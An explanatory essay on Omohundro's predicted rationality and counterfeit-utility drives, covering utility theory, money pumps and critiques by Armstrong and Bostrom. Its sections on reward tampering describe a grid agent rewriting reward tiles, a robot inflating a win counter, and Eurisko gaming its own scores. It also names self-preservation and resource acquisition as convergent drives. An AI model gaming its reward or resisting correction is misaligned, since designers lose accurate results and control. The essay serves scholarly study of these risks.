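# Two early predictions about AI: that it would make itself a coherent utility maximizer, and that it would refuse counterfeit utility

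## Utility, reward and instrumental goals: the terms needed

In papers from 2007 and 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted how advanced AI systems would behave once they could inspect and rewrite themselves. Two of his predictions concern the form of a system's goals rather than the resources it would gather. The rationality drive is the predicted tendency of an AI to remove its own inconsistencies until it acts as an expected-utility maximizer. The counterfeit-utility drive is the predicted tendency of an AI to protect its measure of success from being faked, including by itself. The first prediction has since led to a dispute over what theorems about consistent preferences imply for AI, and the second to research on systems that interfere with their own reward. The vocabulary comes from decision theory, reinforcement learning and, for one term, a 1950s rat laboratory.

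An agent is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person, an animal or a program. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Someone who packs an umbrella for a long walk usually does so only to stay dry. On a cloudless morning she will leave the umbrella at home, though she wants to stay dry just as much. Some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals, and writers on AI call these convergent. Money is the standard human example, since it helps both someone who wants a boat and someone who wants to endow a school.

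### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Bentham and Mill took the number to measure pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure only preference, so a person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function in the same sense as someone who prefers the dinners.

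Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring. What they face is closer to a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = Σ p(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of 0 and a 0.4 chance of 10, so its expected utility is 4. Taking it gives 5 for certain, so the person should take it.

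If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Choices under risk therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as the ranking of the outcomes, and it is not obvious where those sizes could come from.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed using lotteries to measure utility, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale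 where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent her preferences equally well.

### The four axioms

That procedure assumes that the traveller judges gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions, or axioms, that her preferences must meet for this assumption to hold.

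- Completeness: given any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. (If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: given a bad, a middling and a good option, there is some probability at which a gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as good as the middling one for certain.
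- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when both become prizes in otherwise identical lotteries. Whatever the two lotteries have in common should make no difference.

All four axioms have critics. The encyclopedia's example against completeness is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational agent need not be able to compare such outcomes, and the AI dispute from 2022 onwards centres on unranked pairs of this kind. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, though they would probably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

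Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two choices about a draw from 100 tickets. In the first, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, while the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But the second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × U($2,500), while the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. People who choose this way often stand by their choices after seeing the conflict explained,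 or at least do not feel irrational, which is why the example is still persuasive.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent with such preferences is coherent.

This is a representation result. It guarantees only that an observer can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. The agent need not calculate utilities or contain anything that resembles a utility function. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make this point by noting that one can also describe the same agent as failing to maximize expected utility, provided one attributes to it degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The theorem also gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. People usually rely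 on money-pump arguments to provide one.

### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. For example, an agent might prefer a plum to a pear, a peach to a plum, and a pear to a peach, and be willing to pay more than a dollar for each swap. It starts with a pear and ten dollars, and a trader offers it one swap after another for a dollar each.

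| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | pear | $10 |
| 1 | pear and $1 | plum | $9 |
| 2 | plum and $1 | peach | $8 |
| 3 | peach and $1 | pear | $7 |

The agent has its pear back and is three dollars poorer, and nothing in its preferences stops it from going round again.

Preferences like these can be more reasonable than the fruit example suggests. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In each of these pairs she prefers the smaller amount, to limit her sugar intake. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they form a circle.

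One objection to the money pump is that a dollar might be more than the agent would pay for a trade. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online post, grants that the trader could then look for a smaller payment, but denies that arbitrarily small payments must exist. Charging a dollar with a tiny probability does not solve this, because someone would need a physical way to produce events that improbable.

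The other objection is that an agent with foresight would avoid the pump. If it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that a refusal ends the trading, it can see that it would pay to swap a peach back for the pear. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with a pear, and it prefers the plum it already holds, so it refuses. It has paid one dollar for a swap it wanted, which is an ordinary purchase. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump, but builds another that works even on an agent with foresight. In the fruit example, the trader first offers to let the agent keep its pear for a dollar, which would end the trading. If the agent declines, the trader offers a free swap for a peach, and if it declines that too, a free swap for a plum. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take the plum over the pear. The middle offer is therefore a choice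 between the peach and the plum, and it would take the peach. That makes the first offer a choice between the pear minus a dollar and the peach, so it pays the dollar. Had it refused every offer, it would have kept the pear for nothing.

This seems a good argument against circular preferences, at least for agents that can plan ahead and expect to keep choosing by the same preferences. The remaining axioms are harder to defend this way. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. His conclusions are about what rationality requires of an agent, and they leave open whether a machine that somebody builds will meet those requirements.

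### Reward and what it stands for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The designer chooses the rule that generates the number. Lecture slides that follow the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, say that a goal should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. They also place the computation of reward in the agent's environment, outside the agent, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

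That last assumption is important, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens without it. In the paper's running example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent receives a number produced by some machinery: a mechanism that collects information about the grid, a program that turns the information into a reward, and perhaps a way for the user to update the program. The paper therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the machinery produces.

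*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of such a grid in which the parameters of the reward rule are tiles on the floor. Each parameter switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. With one diamond and three rocks, an agent that does the job properly can get a reward of at most 1 per step. An agent that first steps on the tile for rocks makes each rock worth +1, and can then get 4 per step by pushing everything into the goal area. The designer gains nothing from the extra reward and ends up with three unwanted rocks in the goal area.

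A utility function ranks states of the world, for example by how many diamonds lie in the goal area. A reward signal is an event inside the world, with physical causes that an agent may be able to influence. As long as the reward mechanism works and nobody tampers with it, maximizing reward looks much the same as maximizing utility, which is probably why people so easily use the two words interchangeably.

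### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Animals have reward machinery too, and in the early 1950s two researchers at McGill University accidentally found a way to trigger it directly. One of them, James Olds, had meant to put an electrode into a rat's midbrain reticular system, a region that controls sleep, but missed. Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of what followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back to that corner. Olds first attributed this to curiosity, but then found that he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step with a shock.

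The experimenters next put the rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm. After 24 hours without food, the rat ran down the right arm, stopped halfway, where it received the current, and never went on to eat. Finally, the experimenters gave a rat a lever that switched on the current. It learned to stimulate itself within two to five minutes and kept doing so about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

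Some critics thought the shock only forced the animal's muscles to move. Olds replied in 1956 that rats learned mazes for brain stimulation much as hungry rats learn them for food, which is hard to explain as a seizure. He later found parts of the hypothalamus where stimulation led rats to press a lever 2,000 times an hour.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word "wirehead" to these experiments and says that the rats lost all interest in food, water, sex and sleep and died early. Olds's account supports the claim about food, but only for one hungry rat in one maze. His rats did sleep, and none of them dies in the passage that Thompson reprints. The comparison with machines doesn't depend on the deaths, because hunger and its satisfaction normally steer a rat towards food, and the electrode delivered the satisfaction without the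 food.

Wireheading is when an agent stimulates or sets its own reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. It is the extreme case of reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes or delivers reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test in a way its designers did not intend, with or without tampering. Yampolskiy's examples of cheating at school can illustrate all three terms. A student who copies a better student's homework is reward hacking, because the grading process is unchanged but the grade no longer reflects any learning. Bribing the teacher is reward tampering. Breaking into the school's computer and entering the top grade is wireheading.

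Usage in the literature is looser than this. Yampolskiy calls all three wireheading, along with forging banknotes. *Causal Machine Learning* restricts the word to rewriting the source code of the reward function, and lists it beside feedback tampering (influencing the people whose judgements train the reward function) and input tampering (manipulating the information the function receives). The most important distinction is the one Everitt and colleagues make between an agent that interferes with the reward process and one that games the reward function without changing it.

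Reward tampering predates modern reinforcement learning and doesn't require great intelligence. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for interesting discoveries and could revise its own rules for doing so. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find it idle in the morning. According to Lenat, whom Yampolskiy quotes, the program had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making a productive discovery, which meant it could meet the standard by doing nothing. Lenat responded by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko could not modify it.

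Everitt and colleagues count tampering as an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it in turn raises the agent's observed reward. For a reward maximizer on the grid, stepping on the tile for rocks meets both conditions. Now replace reward with utility in the second condition, and give the agent a utility function that counts diamonds in the goal area. The agent can still reach the tile, but standing on it moves no diamonds, so it has no reason to go there. Omohundro's counterfeit-utility drive is in effect a prediction that advanced systems will be agents of this second kind.

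## 2007–2008: Omohundro's case for the two drives

Omohundro made his case in two papers, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and in several talks from the same period. He came to the subject from software engineering. He began a talk at Stanford in October 2007 with a list of expensive bugs, including the overflow error that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and concluded that people should not be writing software. He wanted to replace them with a self-improving system, a program that has models of its own code, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, monitors itself as it runs, and can change any part of itself. He knew of at least five groups trying to build one, but none had succeeded.

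Omohundro argued that many of the changes such a program makes to itself can be predicted, even though it could change anything its makers understand about it today. If systems change themselves to serve their goals better, many of the changes will be the same whatever the goals are. He called the resulting tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot built only to play chess, and Omohundro (2008) opens with the claim that even this robot will be dangerous unless its designers are very careful.

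The argument doesn't depend on how the robot works. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all qualify if they are powerful enough.

### Two lists of drives

In the abstract of his 2007 paper, Omohundro names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Neither the rationality drive nor the counterfeit-utility drive is among them. Earlier in the abstract, he says that self-improvement makes systems converge on a rational architecture, which he credits to von Neumann's work in microeconomics. He followed the same order in his talks. At a conference in November 2007, he first argued that AIs would become rational, then presented the drives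 as things that virtually any rational agent would do.

The 2008 paper has a different list, with a heading for each item.

| Tendency | 2007 abstract | 2008 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement | starting point | own heading |
| Rationality | what systems converge on | own heading |
| Preserving the utility function | absent | own heading |
| Preventing counterfeit utility | absent | own heading |
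| Self-preservation | drive | own heading |
| Resource acquisition | drive | shares a heading with efficiency |
| Efficiency | drive | shares a heading with resource acquisition |
| Creativity | drive | absent |

Omohundro still bases some of his other predictions on rationality, though the new headings present it as one prediction among six. After arguing for it, he proceeds "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and he next derives that they will protect their utility functions.

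### Why a system would remove its own inconsistencies

Omohundro's argument starts with self-modification. A better learning algorithm improves every later action, so a system with goals has a strong reason to install one, but a botched change would do damage for just as long. If the chess robot's goals are only implicit in a complicated program, a later rewrite will probably fail to preserve them, and a future version that no longer has chess as a goal would be a disaster by the present robot's goals. The robot therefore has a reason to work out what its goals are and write them down.

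A robot with a single goal, such as playing perfect chess, might not need a utility function. But if its owner also wants it to play checkers, it has to decide how to divide its study time, and so how much a little more skill at one game is worth in terms of the other. A utility function specifies this trade-off. The robot also can't know in advance how much an afternoon spent on a particular opening will help. One way to handle that uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

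Nothing so far forces the robot to use that rule rather than another. Omohundro then brings in what he calls the expected utility theorem. In his version, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of subjective probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence). Otherwise it is vulnerable, meaning that it can lose resources with no benefit by its own values. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore drive in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody is trying to take advantage of them.

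That goes beyond the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Showing that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom takes a separate money-pump argument for each axiom. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued that the 2007 paper's proof has gaps. Circular preferences are the easiest case. Omohundro spends only a few sentences on completeness in the November 2007 talk, where he says that the system might face a choice between any two outcomes, and then "It has to make a choice!" This doesn't seem to establish completeness, since an agent can pick one of two options without having decided that it is at least as good as the other.

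People regularly break these rules and still get by. Omohundro explains this by arguing that markets and evolution repair only the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. A person who will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money attracts others who offer those bets, and natural selection tends to remove behavioural flaws that predators exploit. Unexploited flaws remain, so people are quite rational in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and much less so in new ones. A self-improving AI could search its own design for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expects it to become rational far faster than species do through biological evolution.

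Whether the search is worth the trouble depends on its cost. In the 2008 talk the AI removes its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In the November 2007 talk Omohundro describes the decision as weighing the cost of a change against the chance that it helps. Put as a formula, the AI should repair a weakness when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the weakness will ever matter, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of the repair. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 would justify spending up to $10. Omohundro thinks c is small, because storing preferences as a utility function costs little more than storing them some other way, and a system that does so can't have circular preferences. L might be large, since a machine could go on making the same mistake for a very long time.

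This argument is somewhat circular, because p × L is itself an expected value, and a system that is not yet rational may not decide by expected values. Omohundro partly answers this by arguing that the system as a whole need not be rational, as long as some of its parts judge the consequences of actions roughly rationally. Those parts will try to extend their rationality to the rest. A system that already maximizes expected utility will see almost any departure from doing so as a loss, so he concludes that self-modification tends to lead toward rationality and rarely away from it. He allows exceptions. A system with a mistaken model of the world might stumble into an improvement by departing from its own calculations, and one that cares about another system's welfare might give away computing power it needs for its own reasoning.

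Many systems consist of parts with their own goals, and the whole can behave badly even when each part is reasonable. A couple who spend their free afternoon arguing about what to do would both be better off compromising. Omohundro sees a similar pressure on the parts of a mind to agree on one utility function, though one part might also seize control and impose its own. He grants that some arrangements may be stable even though the parts keep different preferences, in which case the whole system may not end up with a single utility function.

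### How far the process goes

Nobody can calculate the expected utility of every possible action, and a chess robot that tried would never make a move. Omohundro therefore expects real systems to approximate rational behaviour and to concentrate their computing power where it matters most.

The Stanford talk contains a small piece of mathematics about how to do this. Two programs share a fixed amount of memory, S, and the system wants to minimize their total running time. If T₁ and T₂ are the running times as functions of memory, and the first program gets s, the total is

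T₁(s) + T₂(S − s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s). At the best division, an extra megabyte would save each program the same amount of time. If an extra megabyte would save the first program three seconds and the second only one, the system should move memory to the first. This assumes that each further megabyte helps less than the one before. Omohundro calls the general version the resource balance principle and applies it to subjects ranging from computer chips to the relative sizes of the heart and lungs.

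This reasoning also applies to thinking. A system could think about what to do, then about how long to think, then about how long to think about that. The regress stops when acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. Likewise, a system should stop looking for its own inconsistencies when finding the next one would take more resources than fixing it is likely to save.

The rationality drive is therefore a prediction about the direction in which an AI will change, and it is hard to test. If an advanced AI has an inconsistency, an observer can't easily tell whether it lacks the drive or has the drive but judged that the repair would take more resources than it was worth. A better test would be to make an inconsistency seriously hinder the AI's goals, give the AI the means to remove it, and see whether it does.

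Many AI designs of the time had no explicit utility function. Omohundro concluded that if such systems will eventually write one for themselves, designers who want to influence its contents should build it in from the start.

### The win counter

Two things can go wrong once a system has a utility function. Somebody might replace the function, as when an arsonist reprograms a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books. Or the function might stay the same while the system's measurement of its own success becomes corrupt, and only this second problem is counterfeit utility. The two are easy to confuse, and Omohundro used crack cocaine as an example of both. In November 2007 he used a person considering trying the drug to illustrate a change of values, while in the 2008 paper he described the user as having a corrupted measuring system.

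According to Omohundro, pleasure is the signal that people are getting what they want, but they can also produce it with chemicals. Some businesses make money from this, and one mutual fund specialized in such businesses. Institutions have similar trouble with their signals. On shopping websites, authors write glowing reviews of their own books, so readers learn to ignore reviewers with only a few reviews. That makes established reviewers worth bribing. Omohundro expects AI systems to need defences against the same kind of arms race.

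His one example from AI is Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying discovery program, though he describes a different failure, not the nights it spent idle. Eurisko gave each of its rules a score from 0 to 1,000, called Worth. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), recalls that one of the first rules the program wrote for itself quickly reached 999. He was excited, but couldn't see what was so good about it. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. In Omohundro's retelling, which Yampolskiy reprints, this "parasite" claimed credit for highly rated rules rather than for conjectures, but the trick is the same. It was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, which led Lenat to put a small part of the program beyond their reach.

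Eurisko is good evidence that parts of a machine can counterfeit the scores it gives them, but not that machines will resist this, since Lenat noticed the parasite and stopped it himself. Omohundro could fairly reply that his prediction is about systems that understand themselves, and Eurisko understood very little. Lenat had stored the program's control code in a form the program could rewrite, but he reports that its attempts always produced bugs.

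Omohundro uses the chess robot to argue that an AI would resist counterfeit utility. Suppose the robot's utility is the total number of games it will win, and it tracks its wins with a counter in memory. It could raise the counter without winning. Before doing so, it uses its model of the world to work out what a version of itself with this habit would do. In the passage that Yampolskiy reprints, the robot predicts that this version would spend its time raising the counter and would win fewer games. It therefore rejects the change and works to prevent it.

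Now suppose the designer instead told the robot to make the number in the counter as large as possible. For the figures below, suppose also that a day of chess brings 20 wins and a day of tampering adds a million to the counter.

| What the utility function counts | Utility from a day of chess | Utility from a day of tampering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 20 | 0 | play chess |
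| The number in the counter | 20 | 1,000,000 | tamper |

Both robots can have the same knowledge and reason equally well. More intelligence would not correct the second one, because it is making no mistake by its own standard. Omohundro compares it to the rat pressing the lever, and says the problem goes away if the designer writes the utility function "in terms of what you actually want to happen in the world".

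He also uses this to explain why people are vulnerable. Suppose a chess machine had evolved without access to its own internals. Winning games was the only way to increase its counter, so a goal of increasing the counter would have worked just as well as a goal of winning, and evolution would not have selected for one over the other. If somebody later gave the machine access to its memory, it would correctly conclude that it could do much better by changing the counter directly than by playing chess.

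So the second prediction holds only for agents whose utility functions refer to the world and who have a good enough model of it. Omohundro is less cautious in the abstract of the 2008 paper, where he expects "almost all systems" to protect their utility measurements from corruption. The rationality drive can't extend the prediction that far. A robot that examines its goals and finds that they refer to a counter will write down a goal about the counter. It will then have a reason to stop its owner from resetting the counter to zero, but no reason to keep the count accurate.

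Omohundro illustrates the same point in the 2008 paper with another case, a system whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero. To get any utility, the system has to replace its function with a constant zero, after which it has no motive to do anything. He thinks such a function is unlikely in practice, because designers want to influence what a system does in the world and care little about its internal representations. That is a fair guess about what designers want, but they may not manage to write a function that captures it. The chess argument requires the robot's model to represent "games of chess" and "winning" correctly, which is probably feasible for chess and much harder for a goal like making people healthy.

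Even if a robot values real victories, some of its subprograms could become parasites. If it rewards them according to a score, they may find ways to raise the score without helping it win. Omohundro suggests that AIs will need something like an internal police force or immune system, which must itself stay uncorrupted. He admits he doesn't know what form this would take.

### Why neither drive is a gain in capability

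A robot that acquires more computers can play better chess, and it could use the same computers to break codes or design drugs. Acquiring resources increases what a system can do, while the rationality and counterfeit-utility drives affect what it does with the abilities it has.

The driver who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago could already have stopped in any of the three cities, so removing his circular preference gives him no new destination and no extra fuel. Likewise, the two chess robots in the table could be equally good at chess, even though one has stopped playing. In November 2007 Omohundro borrowed an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code, and described a rational AI as a device for converting resources into expected utility. In this analogy, acquiring resources means getting more pizza. The rationality drive stops the programmer from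 writing code one day and deleting it the next, and the counterfeit-utility drive stops him from reporting code he never wrote.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. An agent that stops wasting fuel has more left for other things, and in the Stanford talk Omohundro says that systems will become rational because that is how they become most efficient. But the saving is a by-product, and searching for inconsistencies and guarding the counter both take computing power that the robot could have used for chess. A system could become very capable while remaining inconsistent, or while caring only about a number in its memory. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more powerful is not by itself evidence for either drive.

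### Does the theorem imply a drive?

In *AI prediction case study 5*, an online extract from a 2012 conference paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each change Omohundro describes makes the AI better at achieving its goal. They think the strong claim needs further assumptions.

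They first test the strong claim on people. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, humans ought to show the drives too. But people are not expected-utility maximizers, and many make no effort to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton even warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. A reader of the post replied that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, since people often give up instrumental goods for final ones. Someone who spends money on a holiday in Tahiti still had a reason to earn it. Omohundro can also reply that people can't rewrite their own minds. Both replies seem right, but they also weaken one piece of his evidence, that Americans and others spend some $8 billion a year on self-improvement products.

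The objection to the rationality drive is more serious. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an agent can be exploited if it can't be described as maximizing expected utility, but they deny that the theorem directly implies the agent will be driven to become a maximizer. One of their reasons is that computation takes resources, so the agent could be only approximately rational and would get only part of the benefit. Omohundro had said this too, and it limits how far the agent will move toward maximizing expected utility without changing the direction.

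Their worry about lost values is harder to answer. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent with vague or scattered goals might decide that writing them down as a utility function is too dangerous, because it could omit something important and never get it back. Omohundro's best reply is that vague goals are in danger anyway, since later rewrites may fail to preserve them. But his own warnings about careless changes to a utility function apply equally to writing the first version, and he gives no reason to think that leaving the goals vague is always riskier than writing them down. In the formula above, c has to include the possible loss of values as well as storage, and it may not be small.

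Armstrong and colleagues also point out that being exploitable in theory is different from being exploited. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but most don't repeatedly lose money to the same blatant trick. An AI that could keep its losses equally small would be under little pressure to eliminate them. A maximizer wouldn't tolerate even a tiny avoidable loss, but an agent that isn't yet a maximizer has no reason to be so strict. Omohundro can reply that inconsistency wastes resources even without an exploiter, and that small losses add up over a long life. He can also say that the system's roughly rational parts would care about those losses. That helps only if those parts control the self-modification, which he doesn't show.

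The remaining reason is that agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion, and a member that broke the agreement could lose more than it gained. Omohundro's example of a quarrelling couple suggests that groups have reasons to become more coherent, but this depends on the group. Armstrong and colleagues think the case for the drive is strongest in a highly competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit an agent's weaknesses.

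They suggest that the argument is still useful as a simplified model, much like supply and demand curves for human buyers and sellers. One could then ask a designer to explain why a particular AI would behave differently. This use seems sensible, but it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to follow the model.

These objections weaken the prediction about the chess robot much less. To refuse to cheat, the robot only has to care about winning games, foresee what will happen if it raises the counter, and compare the two results. It could have circular preferences about cities and no settled view on the value of checkers, and still leave the counter alone.

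## 2010–2014: the later lists leave both drives out

Other writers soon took up Omohundro's predictions, mainly for what they implied about survival and resources. The best-known later list is by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named five goals that he expected almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to pursue. In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, Omohundro (2014) gave a shorter list than he had in 2008.

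| List | Entries | Rationality | Counterfeit utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omohundro, 2007 | efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, creativity | what self-improving systems converge on | no entry |
| Omohundro, 2008 | self-improvement, rationality, preserving the utility function, preventing counterfeit utility, self-preservation, acquiring and using resources | own entry | own entry |
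| Bostrom, 2012 | self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection, resource acquisition | discussed under cognitive enhancement | no entry |
| Omohundro, 2014 | self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, efficiency | assumed, because designers will want it | no entry |

Self-preservation and resource acquisition appear in all four lists, and both could bring a machine into conflict with people. Only the 2008 paper has entries for the rationality and counterfeit-utility drives, so a newcomer could easily miss them. The LessWrong Wiki page *Basic AI drives* mentions that Omohundro gave two lists, but it lists only the four drives from 2007 alongside Bostrom's five.

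Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will pursue these goals. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Together they imply that an extremely intelligent machine could have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal and still try to acquire the Earth's resources to do it.

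In a note, Bostrom credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. His example is that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, though most have good reasons to. He says his treatment differs from Omohundro's "in some other more substantial ways" but doesn't specify them.

One difference is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent agent is therefore by definition good at most of what Omohundro expected a system to become good at. But Bostrom allows that such an agent could lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, which leaves open whether it would remove its remaining inconsistencies.

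### Whether incoherence costs enough to remove

Bostrom thinks that many agents will want to become more rational and intelligent, because this usually helps them achieve their final goals. He makes an exception for some kinds of incoherent belief. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. It would be willing to pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

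Omohundro saw vulnerabilities like this as a reason for an AI to remove every inconsistency it has the resources to remove. Bostrom denies that Dutch books give agents a strong general reason to do this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, won't lose much by having some incoherent beliefs. It may even gain from them, by saving mental effort or by making a better impression on others. An agent may also prefer less intelligence if intelligence uses too many resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

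Under the earlier formula, an agent should repair a weakness when p × L > c. In those terms, Bostrom's point is that p can be tiny and that c has to include any benefit the agent was getting from the inconsistency.

Bostrom's argument applies directly to part of the rationality drive, since Omohundro's theorem requires consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. But Omohundro's main examples are about preferences, and Bostrom's passage doesn't discuss those. Some of the reasoning still carries over. The agent with circular preferences about fruit loses nothing if nobody offers it a trade. It could also adopt a rule that works like refusing to bet, such as never making more than two swaps a day. That would limit its losses while leaving its preferences circular, so an agent can protect itself from exploitation without becoming coherent.

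The case for repair is stronger for preferences than for beliefs, though, partly because incoherent preferences can guarantee a loss without anyone exploiting them. Omohundro's driver wastes fuel going round three cities just by acting on his preferences. Incoherent beliefs can also do damage without a bookmaker, because almost any action is a bet of some kind (leaving the umbrella at home is a bet against rain). But a guaranteed loss from incoherent beliefs requires the right combination of bets at the right prices, which seldom comes about unless somebody arranges it.

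Circular preferences also tend to be easier to repair than inconsistent beliefs. An agent can rank a hundred outcomes by giving each one a number, which rules out circular preferences among them. But thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, more than a billion, and a straightforward check that the agent's beliefs about them are consistent has to consider every combination. There are shortcuts when most of the questions are unrelated, but perfect coherence across a large body of beliefs is probably out of reach for any real system. Bostrom's argument therefore seems right about beliefs and much weaker about circular preferences.

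His section on goal-content integrity raises a more serious problem for the rationality drive, though he doesn't present it as one. Like Omohundro, Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals. He lists several exceptions, and at the end of the section he mentions that some people might want to make their final goals less inconsistent. To break a circle of preferences, an agent has to give up one of them. The agent with the fruit could reverse any one of its three preferences, and each reversal would give a different ranking. If it cares about all three for their own sake, it loses something by its present standards whichever one it reverses. Omohundro has the system work out its utility function before protecting it, which avoids a direct clash between the two drives but doesn't settle which preference to give up.

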